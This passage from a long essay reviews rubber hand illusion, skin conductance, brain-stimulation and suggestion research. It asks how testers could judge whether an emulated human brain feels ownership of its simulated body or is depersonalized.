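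| Experiment | People | Threat | Larger response after touches in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petkova and Ehrsson | 10, 13, 12 and 20 | Knife | Yes, in all four groups |
| *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* | 44 | Threat to the rubber hand | Yes |
| O’Kane and Ehrsson | 43 | Knife | Not in the planned comparison, but in one added afterward |
| Ohata and Ehrsson | 40 | Spiders, near and far | No |
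| Karolinska poster | 30 | Knife | Yes for the normal body, no for the scrambled one |

O'Kane and Ehrsson's result is the most awkward, because the questionnaire and the sweat response disagreed. People reported owning the mannequin whether the experimenter touched one part of it or three in time with touches on their own body. But when the knife appeared, they sweated less if three parts had been touched in time than if one had, and no more than if the touches had been out of time. O'Kane and Ehrsson suspect this was because the knife always approached the left leg, while the extra touches were on the right side of the body. If they are right, small details of the setup can hide the effect of ownership on sweating.

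In Ohata and Ehrsson's study, people who felt that the mannequin's body was their own reported more fear of nearby spiders, but neither ownership nor distance had a significant effect on their sweating. Perhaps felt fear and bodily arousal depend on partly separate brain systems, as other researchers have argued. The spiders may also have been not frightening enough, or too familiar after 28 appearances. The effects of ownership and distance on sweating both narrowly missed significance, so the experiment doesn't show that sweating is unaffected.

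The Karolinska experiments are the best evidence for the measure. In the first, with 42 people, synchronous touch increased ownership of the whole body more when its parts were in their normal places than when they were scrambled. Ownership of the individual parts did not differ in this way. In the second, 30 people saw a knife threaten both the normal and the scrambled body, and synchronous touch increased the bodily response only for the normal body. The touches were equally well timed for both bodies, so timing alone can't explain the result.

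### Does the response show ownership?

Even when the effect appears, the size of a person's response may reveal little about how much ownership they feel. In *I am where I believe my body is* (2024), Frisco, Bruno and colleagues had 80 people watch a virtual knife stab an avatar's hand or leg after two minutes of synchronous touch. The correlation between skin response and reported embodiment was 0.13, and the data were about twice as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one. In the Karolinska experiment, by contrast, the correlation with ownership of the whole body was 0.48.

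The two figures may not conflict as much as they seem to. Frisco and colleagues correlated each person's typical response with the increase in their embodiment score during the touching. Many participants already felt that the body was theirs after looking at it for a minute, and someone who felt complete ownership from the start would show hardly any increase. The study also had no condition in which the touches were out of time. The Karolinska researchers compared changes in the response between the normal and the scrambled body, which removes differences in how much each person sweats in general. Even so, a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the differences between people.

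People also react to threats against bodies they don't feel are theirs. In *The virtual-hand illusion*, Ma and Hommel (2013) had 18 people control a virtual hand that moved either with their own hand or two seconds late. Either a ball bounced on the virtual palm or a knife cut it and drew blood. The ball produced a larger response when the hand moved without the delay. The knife produced a large response in both cases, even though people reported much less ownership of the delayed hand. Ma and Hommel point out that brain areas active during one's own pain are also active when one sees a stranger pricked with a pin. A gruesome threat may therefore make people sweat whether or not they feel the hand is theirs, in which case a milder threat would be a better test of ownership. This doesn't fit Petkova and Ehrsson's results, in which responses to the knife did differ between the two conditions.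 However, their mannequin filled the participant's view, while Ma and Hommel's hand was on a screen.

Imagination can raise the response as well. Hägni, Eng and colleagues (*Observing Virtual Arms that You Imagine Are Yours Increases the Galvanic Skin*, 2008) had one group watch a pair of virtual arms intercept balls, while another watched and imagined that the arms were their own. The second group responded more to a sudden threat. Expectation may also play a part, because people can often guess which condition is supposed to work (*Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, 2021).

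The reaction may also depend on control, a possibility that matters more for emulations. Zhang and Hommel (2015), in *Body ownership and response to threat*, measured anxiety with a questionnaire because they regard skin conductance as too unselective to identify any one emotion. Their 96 participants moved a virtual human hand or cat's claw to catch coins and dodge falling knives. Anxiety was higher when the hand or claw moved without delay, and the increase was about the same for both. Yet in a pilot study with other people, moving without delay had increased only the feeling of control over the claw, not the feeling that it was part of the body.

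Zhang and Hommel conclude that anxiety and ownership are closely related, but the results with the claw suggest that control alone may be enough to make people anxious. If the same is true of sweating, an emulated person with full control of a body that did not feel like theirs could still respond normally to the knife. Researchers could test this by threatening a virtual hand that biological people control perfectly but do not feel they own.

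### Racing hearts and the virtual pit

Researchers have also used stress as a sign of presence. In the best-known experiment, which Michael Meehan and colleagues published in 2002, people walked from an ordinary virtual room into one with a narrow ledge around a deep pit. Their hearts sped up, as they would at the edge of a real drop. The increase was larger when people could feel the edge of a real wooden ledge under their feet, and when the picture updated 30 times a second instead of 15. Heart rate was a better measure than skin conductance in these experiments.

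A sudden threat often slows the heart for the first few seconds, as it does in an animal that freezes. Slater's group measured this slowing in a 2010 study in which men saw a scene either through a virtual girl's eyes, with her body in place of their own, or from the side. When a virtual woman later slapped the girl, the men's hearts slowed more if they had earlier seen through the girl's eyes. Averaging heart rate over a whole minute could hide the response, because the early slowing and later speeding up might cancel out.

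Fear can indicate presence only in frightening places. A person at the edge of a pit should be afraid if the pit seems real, but a kitchen isn't frightening however real it seems. An emulated person could therefore show fear at the pit and still find their home unconvincing.

*Assessing virtual reality presence through physiological measures* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 articles on such methods. Of the studies that used them, 40 percent recorded the heart's electrical activity and 33 percent the skin's. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the signals is specific to presence, since researchers use the same ones to measure stress and mental effort. Skin conductance also changes with movement, humidity and laboratory temperature. Wang and colleagues recommend combining several signals with questionnaires. This could help if the signals have different sources of error,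 but heart rate and sweating both respond to arousal, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of presence than it seems.

### Could it judge one person?

Nearly all these findings are differences between averages. *Body visual discontinuity affects feeling of ownership and skin conductance responses* (2015) reports typical figures. The average response to a threat to the virtual hand was over 70 percent larger when the arm was complete than when the wrist was missing. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67), which psychologists consider medium to large.

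That is not enough to judge an individual. Suppose that responses in the two conditions follow bell curves of equal width, and a tester uses a cutoff halfway between the averages to guess which condition a response came from. The tester will be right with probability

Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For *d* = 0.67 this is 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. To be right 95 percent of the time, the tester would need a *d* of about 3.3, five times as large. Real responses are usually skewed, which would change the exact numbers but not the conclusion.

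Comparing a person with themselves is more promising. A tester could threaten the same person many times in both conditions and average the results to reduce chance variation. But repetition also weakens the response. Ohata and Ehrsson cite a full-body illusion study in which responses to repeated knife threats faded exponentially. If each response were 20 percent smaller than the one before, the tenth would be only 13 percent as large as the first. Because of this fading, O'Kane and Ehrsson showed the knife in only three of their six conditions.

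In principle, testers could avoid this problem with an emulation by restoring it from the same snapshot before every trial, so that it had no memory of earlier knife threats. They would have to vary the random noise in the brain model, because identical starting conditions and inputs could otherwise produce identical responses. A hundred runs might then give a precise estimate for one person, but would also mean frightening that person in each run.

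Even precise measurements would not be enough, because some healthy people barely sweat in response to anything. Testers would also need recordings of the original person made before the scan, preferably on several days. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend following individuals over time, because people differ so much that the group average can mislead.

### What happens in depersonalization?

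If depersonalized people feel detached from their bodies, they might stay calm when something threatens those bodies. In 2002 Mauricio Sierra and colleagues found some support for a related idea. They showed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures to 15 patients with depersonalization disorder, 11 patients with anxiety disorders and 15 healthy people. The depersonalized patients had smaller and slower skin conductance responses to the unpleasant pictures. But they responded faster than the healthy group when someone clapped unexpectedly or when they sighed. Their sweat glands and nerves evidently worked, so something seemed to be suppressing their reaction to unpleasant things in particular.

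Matthias Michal and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2013. They played emotional sounds to 22 patients with the disorder and 15 other patients with similar levels of anxiety and depression. The depersonalized patients rated the sounds as more neutral, yet their skin responded more strongly. The choice of comparison group and the use of sounds instead of pictures may each explain part of the disagreement. If Michal's result is right, depersonalization can leave the bodily reaction intact while the person no longer feels it, so a normal response would not show that someone is well.

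Neither study involved a threat to the person's body. A 2018 experiment by Hayley Dewe and colleagues came closer. They tested 90 people from the general population, using a harmless procedure that looked as if it would injure the participant's hand. Participants also watched the procedure happen to someone else. People more prone to depersonalization responded less when their own hand was the target, and people more prone to derealization responded less when the target was the other person.

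This pattern is appealing because it matches detachment from oneself and detachment from the world. It could also be useful for an emulated person, since both threats can occur in one simulated room. But it consists of correlations across healthy people with mild tendencies, so it is not a sound basis for diagnosing a patient, let alone an emulation.

Other work suggests that what a body represents to a person can also affect the response. In *The manipulation of top-down interpretation as one's symptomatic body reduces the sense*, synchronous touch increased the response to a threat when the artificial body had no special association or represented a neutral version of the participant, but made no significant difference when the body represented a negative version. An emulated person who disliked their new body might therefore respond weakly without being depersonalized.

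There is also little evidence about what happens when people lose ownership of their real hand, which is the change an emulation tester would look for. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership does not interfere* (2019) describes an attempt to produce this loss in 17 people, who saw and felt touches that either matched or didn't, with the hand in a matching or mismatched position. After correction for multiple comparisons, responses to threat did not differ significantly between the four conditions. A second analysis suggested a lower response when only the touches were mismatched, but not when both touch and position were mismatched, where the researchers had expected the biggest drop.

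### An emulation without sweat glands

In an emulation, a flat skin response might have nothing to do with what the person feels. Sandberg and Bostrom's "adequate" body only needs to let its owner function, and a programmer could easily leave out sweat glands, since a simulated body won't overheat unless someone programs it to. The emulated brain could then be alarmed and send the right signals without producing a skin response, because the glands don't exist.

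The relationship between nerve signals and skin conductance makes the problem clearer. To a good approximation,

conductance(*t*) = baseline + ∫ *s*(*u*) *h*(*t* − *u*) d*u*

Here *s*(*u*) is the activity of the sympathetic nerves at an earlier time *u*, and *h* describes how the glands and skin respond to a single burst of that activity, with a quick rise and a slow decline. In biological people, researchers usually record only the conductance on the left and have to estimate *s* from it. In an emulation with no sweat glands, *h* is zero, so the conductance stays at its baseline however active the nerves are, and *s* can't be recovered from it.

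But testers would not need to work backward, because they could record *s* directly, or at least the signals in the emulated brain that drive it. The last nerve cells on this pathway inside the central nervous system are in the spinal cord. If the emulation included only the brain, testers could record the brainstem cells that send signals down to them. Either recording would come from the emulated person, whereas the sweat would come partly from a model of skin that might have been built from someone else's data. Either would also avoid the effects of humidity and badly attached electrodes.

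To compare the results with human studies, testers could feed the outgoing signal into a separate model of human sweat glands, used only for measurement, so the person would not feel any sweat. The model would produce scores in the same units as those studies, but it would first need validation against biological people. Researchers can already use fine needle electrodes to record the sympathetic nerves that supply human skin, so they could measure nerve activity and sweating together in volunteers and fit *h* to the results.

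Testers should also include a stimulus unrelated to the body, as Sierra and colleagues did with the clap. This stimulus, together with the outgoing signal, would help them find the cause of a weak response.

| What testers find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The outgoing signal rises at the knife, but the simulated skin stays dry | The sweat glands are missing or faulty |
| The signal rises at a sudden clap, but not at the knife | The alarm system works, and the knife does not alarm this person |
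| The signal rises at neither | The brain model has a fault, or the original person hardly responded either |
| The signal rises equally for a knife at the person's hand and one at a stranger's | The person reacts to knives in general, or feels strongly for others |

In the second case, low ownership would be only one possible explanation. The person may have been threatened with a knife too many times already, or may know that nothing can injure the simulated body. Knowing this would not necessarily keep them calm, since Petkova and Ehrsson's participants could plainly see that the mannequin was a mannequin and still sweated. But those participants had spent their lives in bodies that could be injured, and someone who has lived for years in a body that can't be might gradually stop reacting.

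A rising signal would also need careful interpretation. Autonomic activity normally runs in a feedback loop: the brain speeds up the heart, sensors in the blood vessels detect the change and signal the brain, and the brain adjusts its output. If the body simulation didn't provide this feedback, the outgoing signal might climb too high or never settle, even in a person who felt fine. Testers would have to check that the signal behaved normally at rest before interpreting a peak. They would also need a brain model that could become aroused. Arousal depends on neuromodulation, which the two reference models described earlier leave out.

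The outgoing signal is therefore better to record than sweat, but recording it doesn't fix any weakness in the human test that arises before the sweat glands. The signal would show that the emulated brain had registered something alarming, but not whether the person felt that the threatened body was theirs. To learn about ownership, testers would still have to weaken the feeling of ownership deliberately, for instance by delaying touches on the person's own simulated body until a second after the person sees them, and check whether the signal fell. They would first need to know that this works in biological people, and the only close attempt discussed here, with 17 participants, found no clear drop.

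## Could ownership or dissociation be read from brain activity or task performance?

Testers could record every model neuron in an emulation at once, so they could look for the feeling of ownership closer to its source than the nerves that drive sweating. They would still need to know which activity to look for, and studies of biological brains offer several candidates. Researchers have also devised tasks in which people's performance depends on what feels like their body.

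### Ownership in premotor and parietal cortex

Brain scans during the rubber hand illusion show extra activity in the premotor cortex, toward the front of the brain, and along the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top. Both areas combine sight, touch and body position. But these scans measure blood flow, which follows the firing of neurons slowly and indirectly. In *Direct Electrophysiological Correlates of Body Ownership in Human Cerebral Cortex*, Guterstam, Collins and colleagues (2018) recorded electrical activity directly from the brains of five patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons had already placed grids of electrodes there to find where their seizures began.

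An experimenter touched each patient's hidden hand and a rubber hand. The touches were simultaneous, a second apart, or simultaneous but with the rubber hand turned the wrong way round. Patients pressed a button when they began to feel that the rubber hand was theirs. All five had earlier rated, from −3 to +3, whether it felt like their hand. They all agreed that it did after simultaneous touches (median 2), and all answered −3 after touches at different times.

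High-gamma activity, fast electrical fluctuations that rise when nearby neurons fire more, was higher during the illusion than in both control conditions at 13 of the 288 electrodes. Six of the 13 were among the 48 electrodes over the premotor and intraparietal areas. The other seven were among the remaining 240 electrodes, where a stricter statistical test applied. Five of the six also passed that test. Premotor activity stayed high between touches, while intraparietal activity followed the touches more closely. Guterstam and colleagues speculate that premotor cortex produces the continuous feeling of ownership. The comparison between the areas is tentative because only two of the patients had electrodes over the intraparietal area.

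Sustained premotor activity is probably the best candidate for a marker of ownership in an emulation. However, the experiment shows what happens when people start to feel that a false hand is theirs. It doesn't show that the same neurons are active all day for a person's real hand, or that they stop firing when the hand no longer feels real. *Depersonalization‐ and derealization‐like phenomena of epileptic origin* offers some indirect support, since it links depersonalization during seizures to premotor cortex and argues that abnormal activity there makes people stop identifying with their bodies.

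Recordings from outside the skull are harder to interpret. *The rubber hand illusion is accompanied by a distributed reduction of alpha* (Sciortino and Kayser, 2022) found that slower rhythms weaken across much of the scalp during the illusion. *Unisensory and Multisensory Processing in the Integration of Bodily Information* also reports weaker alpha rhythms (about 8 to 12 cycles a second), but notes that earlier researchers had attributed the drop over visual areas to people paying more attention to the rubber hand. In *Multivariate Analysis of Evoked Responses during the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Sciortino and Kayser suggest that studies disagree because they compare different sets of conditions, and the conditions within each set differ in more than ownership.

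The same problem affects an experiment described in *An embodied perspective*. People in a brain scanner were immersed in lifelike scenes where they saw a mannequin's body in place of their own. Activity patterns in the left angular gyrus, the right precuneus and both hippocampi predicted whether their ownership of the mannequin was strong or weak. But in the "strong" condition, people saw and felt touches at the same time, so the patterns might partly reflect that timing.

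Attempts to change ownership by stimulating these areas have had mixed results. According to the systematic review *Neural mechanisms underlying the Rubber Hand Illusion*, stimulating ventral premotor or inferior parietal cortex from outside the head did not strengthen the illusion. Stimulation did provide evidence that a visual area specialized for bodies contributes to the illusion.

### A slow rhythm and the pilot's chair

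Ketamine, an anesthetic, makes people feel detached at doses too low to put them to sleep. Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020), in *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, gave it to mice. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, deep in the back of the brain, began firing together one to three times a second. On a hot surface, the mice still flicked their paws by reflex but no longer licked them to cool them, as though they felt the heat without minding it. Undrugged mice behaved the same way when the researchers used light to drive the same neurons at that rhythm.

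The human evidence came from one patient with epilepsy, who felt detached just before each seizure. The patient described being "outside the pilot's chair, looking at, but not controlling, the gauges" (Goldman, *Researchers pinpoint brain circuitry underlying dissociative experiences*). Electrodes inside the brain detected a rhythm of about three cycles a second in the posteromedial cortex, which corresponds to the region in the mice. A brief current there produced the same feeling without a seizure.

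Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021), in *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, point out that this current alternated 50 times a second, so the feeling did not require stimulation at the slow rhythm. They also note that the rhythm appeared in mice only at doses equivalent to 2 to 3 milligrams per kilogram in people, while researchers usually produce dissociation in people with less than 1 milligram per kilogram. A similar rhythm accompanies absence seizures, in which people go blank for a few seconds, so the rhythm seen in mice might be a sign of fading consciousness, which can occur with detachment or soon after it.

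In *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol* (2023), Tian, Lewis and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients before surgery. After a low dose of ketamine, the patients' answers on a short form of the CADSS indicated dissociation, and activity at three to four cycles a second increased in the posteromedial cortex. This makes the finding from one patient considerably more credible. But the same activity also increased in part of the frontal cortex, and when seven of the patients received propofol, an anesthetic that makes people unconscious, it increased far more and across most of the brain.

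Reviewers still disagree about the rhythm. *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy* describes it as a likely basis of dissociation across species. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* says that scalp recordings can't reliably detect it, and that nobody has validated a way to infer from them what people feel on ketamine. Testers could easily record the rhythm in an emulation, but they would have to rule out a seizure or loss of consciousness before treating it as a sign of detachment.

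### Floating, falling and silent sites

In *Causal Evidence for the Processing of Bodily Self in the Anterior Precuneus*, Lyu and Parvizi (2023) applied current to several places in the posteromedial cortex of nine patients with epilepsy. All nine felt a change in their sense of the body when the current reached the anterior precuneus, but not when it was applied elsewhere. In Goldman (2023), *Where in the brain is my sense of self?*, Parvizi says patients felt as if they were floating when the current was on the right side and falling when it was on the left. The world around them seemed unreal, and three reported clear depersonalization. None of them saw themselves from above, and they still felt they were inside their bodies.

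This fits poorly with the mouse experiments, because current applied to the retrosplenial region had no such effect. The conflict is not decisive, though, because a rapid current may not have the same effect as a slow rhythm.

A larger study shows that a tester would have to choose locations in the brain precisely. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, collected results from stimulating 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 people. Stimulation at 84 sites produced complex bodily experiences, such as floating, depersonalization, or foreboding with a changed heart rate. At nearly two-thirds of the 660 sites, people noticed nothing, and some of these silent sites were only millimeters from responsive ones. Sites tended to be silent if they lacked connections with the posterior insula, an area that processes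 signals from inside the body.

*Neural bases of the bodily self revealed by electrical brain stimulation* (Dary, Lagarde and colleagues, 2025) searched records of 11,004 stimulations in 354 patients. Only 78 stimulations, in 50 patients, had disturbed the bodily self. The disturbances included 23 cases of depersonalization, 17 of altered self-location and 15 of altered agency. They came from stimulating many areas, including the insula, the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, so a tester would probably have to read the state of a whole network. The builders of an emulation would know that network's wiring, which should help.

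### The brain's response to a heartbeat

Each heartbeat produces a small electrical response in the brain, which is far too weak to see in a single recording. Researchers therefore average the signal over many beats. If the heart beats at times *t*₁ to *t*_N, the heartbeat-evoked potential at a delay *u* after the beat is

HEP(*u*) = (1/*N*) Σ signal(*tᵢ* + *u*)

Averaging the brain's electrical activity over many heartbeats removes most activity unrelated to the heart and leaves a response called the heartbeat-evoked potential. *Altered patterns of heartbeat-evoked potentials in depersonalization/derealization disorder* (Schulz, Koester and colleagues, 2015) measured this response in 23 patients with depersonalization and 24 healthy people. The two groups had responses of similar size, but paying attention to their heartbeat increased the response only in the healthy people.

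The difference makes sense if depersonalized people have trouble attending to their bodies, and Gatus and colleagues suggest using the response to detect brief depersonalization in virtual reality. But the difference is modest (*p* = 0.031) and the groups were small. Changes in the response are also not specific to depersonalization. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* lists them in depression, generalized anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder.

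In *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*, 24 patients with depersonalization sensed their heartbeats as accurately as 26 healthy people, although they scored far higher on the Cambridge scale. An emulated person could therefore count heartbeats perfectly and still feel detached. An emulation without a simulated heart would have no beats to count and no times *tᵢ* from which to calculate the response.

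### Where the hand seems to be

Proprioceptive drift, the shift in a hand's felt position toward a false hand, is the best-known performance measure of ownership. Researchers have often used it as an objective check on questionnaires because it doesn't require people to say anything about ownership.

However, drift and ownership don't always change together. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, found drift in where people felt their finger was even when they only looked at the rubber hand without any stroking, which is unlikely to produce ownership. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling*, moved people's real hands during the illusion, too slowly for them to notice. This strongly changed the drift but not people's ratings of ownership.

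The relationship between drift and ownership also depends on how the illusion is produced. In *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*, the two correlated at 0.66 when an experimenter stroked the hands of 20 people. When movement produced the illusion instead, the hand's felt position barely drifted and the correlation was not significant. This seriously limits drift as a test for an emulated person, whose ownership of a body would presumably depend a great deal on moving it.

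Some findings suggest a closer link between drift and ownership. Abdulkarim, Hayatou and Ehrsson (2021), in *Sustained rubber hand illusion after the end of visuotactile stimulation*, found that both fade at similar rates once the stroking stops. This fits the other results if the illusion causes drift but not the reverse, or if the same touches cause both. Either way, drift can't be used to measure ownership. It also has some of the problems of self-report. Tamè, Linkenauger and Longo (2018), in *Dissociation of feeling and belief in the rubber hand illusion*, found more drift when they asked people where their hand felt as if it was than where they believed it was.

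In an emulation, drift could also depend on how well the body is simulated. If the simulated joints sent only crude signals about the arm's position, the person would rely more on sight and might feel their arm to be wherever they saw a hand.

### Which hand feels more like yours?

Chancel and Ehrsson (2020), in *Which hand is mine?*, wanted a measure more direct than drift or sweating and less open to bias than a questionnaire. Participants saw two rubber hands side by side above their hidden real hand. Robots tapped all three hands six times in 12 seconds, matching the taps on one rubber hand to those on the real hand and tapping the other slightly later. Participants then had to choose which rubber hand felt more like their own. About 20 to 25 percent of people don't reliably experience the rubber hand illusion, and the researchers excluded them.

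Signal detection theory separates two things that affect the answers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a person's feeling of ownership distinguishes the matching hand from the other one. Bias, written *C*, is a preference for one answer whatever the taps are doing. Let *H* be how often someone answers "right" when the right hand is the matching one, and *F* how often they answer "right" when the left hand is. Lanfranco, Chancel and Ehrsson (2024), in *Texture congruence modulates perceptual bias but not sensitivity to visuotactile stimulation*, use these formulas:

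*d*′ = (*Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)) / √2

*C* = −(*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)) / 2

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *Z*(0.5) is 0 and *Z*(0.84) is about 1. Suppose Ana and Ben each complete 200 trials, half of them with the right hand matching.

| | "Right" when the right hand matches | "Right" when the left hand matches | *d*′ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1.4 | 0 |
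| Ben | 93 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

For Ana, *Z*(*H*) is 0.99 and *Z*(*F*) is −0.99, so *d*′ is 1.98/√2, or 1.4. Ben is no more sensitive than Ana but prefers the right hand, so he would seem better at the task to someone who looked only at trials with a matching right hand.

In data from 21 people, when plastic probes touched all three hands, sensitivity rose from about 0.8 with the mismatched taps 50 milliseconds out of time to about 2.6 at 200 milliseconds. Touching one rubber hand with a different material from the real hand changed people's bias but not their sensitivity.

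People might solve the task by comparing the timing of the taps and ignoring how the hands feel. *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* (Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by turning the rubber hands 90 degrees, which abolishes the illusion but doesn't change the timing of the taps. Performance fell to chance, so people had apparently been relying on the feeling of ownership. With the hands in a natural position, they performed above chance at a delay of 31 milliseconds but not at 18, and their ratings of how clear the feeling was also became informative at 31 milliseconds.

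In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception*, D’Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether a single rubber hand felt like their own, yes or no. Among 46 people, those with faster alpha rhythms over parietal cortex were more sensitive to delays between seeing and feeling a touch. The team then applied weak alternating current to the scalps of 30 people. Average sensitivity was 1.38 with current at 8 cycles a second, 1.68 with sham stimulation and 1.92 at 13 cycles a second, while bias did not change significantly. An emulation with unusually slow alpha rhythms might therefore tolerate longer delays.

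High sensitivity doesn't mean strong ownership, though. In a yes-or-no task, *d*′ is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), where *H* is how often the person says yes to touches in time and *F* is how often they say yes to delayed ones. Someone who says yes to 80 percent of touches in time and 36 percent of delayed ones has a *d*′ of 1.2, and so does a severely depersonalized person who says yes to 20 percent and 2 percent. Only their bias differs, at −0.2 and 1.4. The lack of ownership would therefore show up in the bias, but a person who was merely cautious about saying yes would have the same score.

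### Do these tasks need a physical body?

In the laboratory, experimenters hide the real hand so that people can feel touches in one place while seeing them in another. An emulation would not need a hidden physical body, because the software could compute sight and touch separately.

The same is true of a whole-body task. Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke (2009), in *Keeping in Touch with One's Self*, attached pairs of vibrators and lights to people's backs and showed them their own backs through a headset. People had to say quickly whether each vibration was high or low on their back while ignoring the lights, and they tended to feel the vibrations as closer to the body they saw.

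| Task | In a biological person | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Proprioceptive drift | Hidden real hand and visible false hand | The hand drawn some distance from where the joint signals place it |
| Choosing between two hands | Hidden real hand and two false hands | Two drawn hands, with the usual hand invisible |
| Yes or no to one hand | Hidden real hand and one false hand | The usual hand in its usual place, with sight of each touch delayed |
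| Vibrations and lights | The person's own back, filmed from behind | The usual body, seen from behind |
| Sensing heartbeats | The person's own heart | A simulated heart that sends signals to the brain model |

Delaying touches to the usual hand would be the most useful of these, because it concerns the body the emulated person lives in. Researchers could give the original person the same task before the scan, using a headset that delayed the view of their own hand. A lower *d*′ after the scan might then point to a timing fault in the body simulation or the brain model.

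### How much could a neural reading prove?

Brain recordings may seem more objective than questionnaires, but researchers found most of these markers by looking for activity that matched what people reported. Guterstam and colleagues had the button press, and Vesuna and colleagues had one patient's account of an aura. A marker found in this way can inherit the errors in the reports. Suppose that

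report = feeling + tendency to agree

and that the two parts are unrelated, with the tendency to agree accounting for 30 percent of the variation in reports. A brain signal that followed only this tendency, and had nothing to do with ownership, would still correlate with reports at √0.3, or 0.55. That is higher than the correlation of 0.48 between sweating and ownership in the Karolinska experiments.

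A good marker of ownership could still become more accurate than any single report. People first judged heat by touch, and thermometers now correct those judgments, partly because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. But errors that everyone makes in the same direction don't cancel out, and an emulated person's reports might also go wrong in ways that nobody's did while researchers were finding the marker.

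Using a marker to diagnose one person is harder still. The heartbeat study found a difference between groups but didn't establish a threshold for diagnosing individuals, and the stimulation results suggest that the right place to record varies over millimeters. Testers could partly solve this by finding the marker in the original person before the scan, then looking for the same activity in the emulation. Electrodes in the brain would record the marker best, but surgeons implant them only for medical reasons.

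A marker could also be missing because of how the emulation was built. In the mouse experiments, ketamine produced the slow rhythm only if the neurons had the HCN1 ion channel. A coarser brain model might leave out individual channels and still support speech, memory and movement, but the slow rhythm might then never appear, even if the emulated person became detached. Conversely, if engineers had adjusted the model until it reproduced normal premotor activity, finding that activity would show only that the adjustment had worked.

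Stimulation provides stronger evidence than correlation because the experimenter changes the brain and the experience changes with it. Lyu and colleagues counted a response only if it recurred when they stimulated the same site again and grew stronger as the current increased, and patients rarely reported anything on sham trials. But the researchers still relied on patients' reports to learn about the experience, and a current may disturb a feeling by disrupting another area connected to the stimulated site.

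Testers could run a more precise version of these experiments on an emulation, if the person agreed. If someone felt detached and their posteromedial cortex showed the slow rhythm, testers could restart the emulation from a snapshot several times, suppressing the rhythm in some runs and making an equally large but irrelevant change in others, without telling the person which change they had made. If the detachment lifted only when the rhythm was suppressed, that would be much better evidence that the rhythm contributes to detachment than finding the two together.

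## How much of a human's answer comes from suggestion and expectation?

Nearly every measure described so far either relies directly on people's reports or was chosen because it matches them. Since 2020, psychologists have argued over what reports of the rubber hand illusion show. One side thinks participants work out what they are supposed to feel, and the more suggestible ones then feel it. If so, embodiment scales partly measure suggestibility, and would do so in an emulated person too.

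### Pretending and really feeling

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that tell participants which answer the researchers expect. They can come from the instructions or from the procedure itself. For example, someone who sees a rubber hand being stroked in time with their own hand, and then has to rate whether it felt like theirs, can easily guess the expected answer.

Participants can comply with these cues by ticking "agree" to be helpful, even though the rubber hand feels like rubber. NeuroBanter's *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020) presents the critics' case that the cues can also change what people feel. Psychologists have long used hypnosis scales to study people's ability to feel what is suggested to them. On one scale, the experimenter suggests that a mosquito has landed on the person's hand, and some people feel it there. Putting people under hypnosis first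 adds only about 10 percent to their responses, so the critics prefer to call this ability phenomenological control. People with this ability can produce an experience in response to a suggestion without feeling that they are doing it on purpose.

There are good reasons to think that experiences produced by suggestion are real. Highly suggestible people behave differently from people who try to imitate them, and some patients have had apparently painless surgery under hypnotic suggestion. Whether the experiences are real would matter a great deal in an emulation, because a person who merely complied with a suggestion would give a false report of how their body felt. If the suggestion made them actually feel it, the report would be true, but engineers would learn little from it about how good the body simulation was.

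### The case for suggestion

Peter Lush, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, first checked whether people can guess the expected answers in the rubber hand illusion. In his experiment, published in 2020, people who had only received a description of the procedure expected the classic result, which is to feel that the rubber hand is their own when it and the real hand are stroked in time, but not when the strokes are out of time. Reader (2022), in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, also found higher expectations for strokes in time. The university's announcement of Lush's study, *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion*, called the illusion "partially or entirely a suggestion effect".

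In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between the rubber hand illusion and suggestibility. They gave 353 psychology students ten suggestions, each scored from 0 to 5 for how strongly the student experienced it, and averaged the scores. The students also went through the rubber hand procedure twice, for a minute each time, once with the strokes in time and once with them out of time. The table gives the correlations for strokes in time.

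| Measure | Correlation with suggestibility |
|---|---|
| Average of the three usual illusion statements | 0.26 |
| "The rubber hand began to resemble my own" hand | 0.31 |
| Proprioceptive drift | 0.11 |

Each extra point of suggestibility was associated with an illusion rating 0.57 points higher on a scale from −3 to +3. Students who expected a stronger illusion also tended to report one (a correlation of 0.23). Lush and colleagues found similar links with suggestibility among people who feel touch or pain when they see someone else touched or hurt.

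Researchers usually answer such worries by pointing to the control condition, in which the strokes are out of time. If people were only saying what the experimenter wanted, the argument goes, they would say it there too. But this works only if people expect equally much from both conditions. A drug trial has the same weakness if patients can tell which pill is the placebo. In the 124 students who received no hint about which condition would work, the average expectation was 0.7 for strokes in time and −0.6 for strokes out of time, also on a scale from −3 to +3. The usual comparison therefore contains two effects:

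difference in ratings = effect of timing + effect of different expectations

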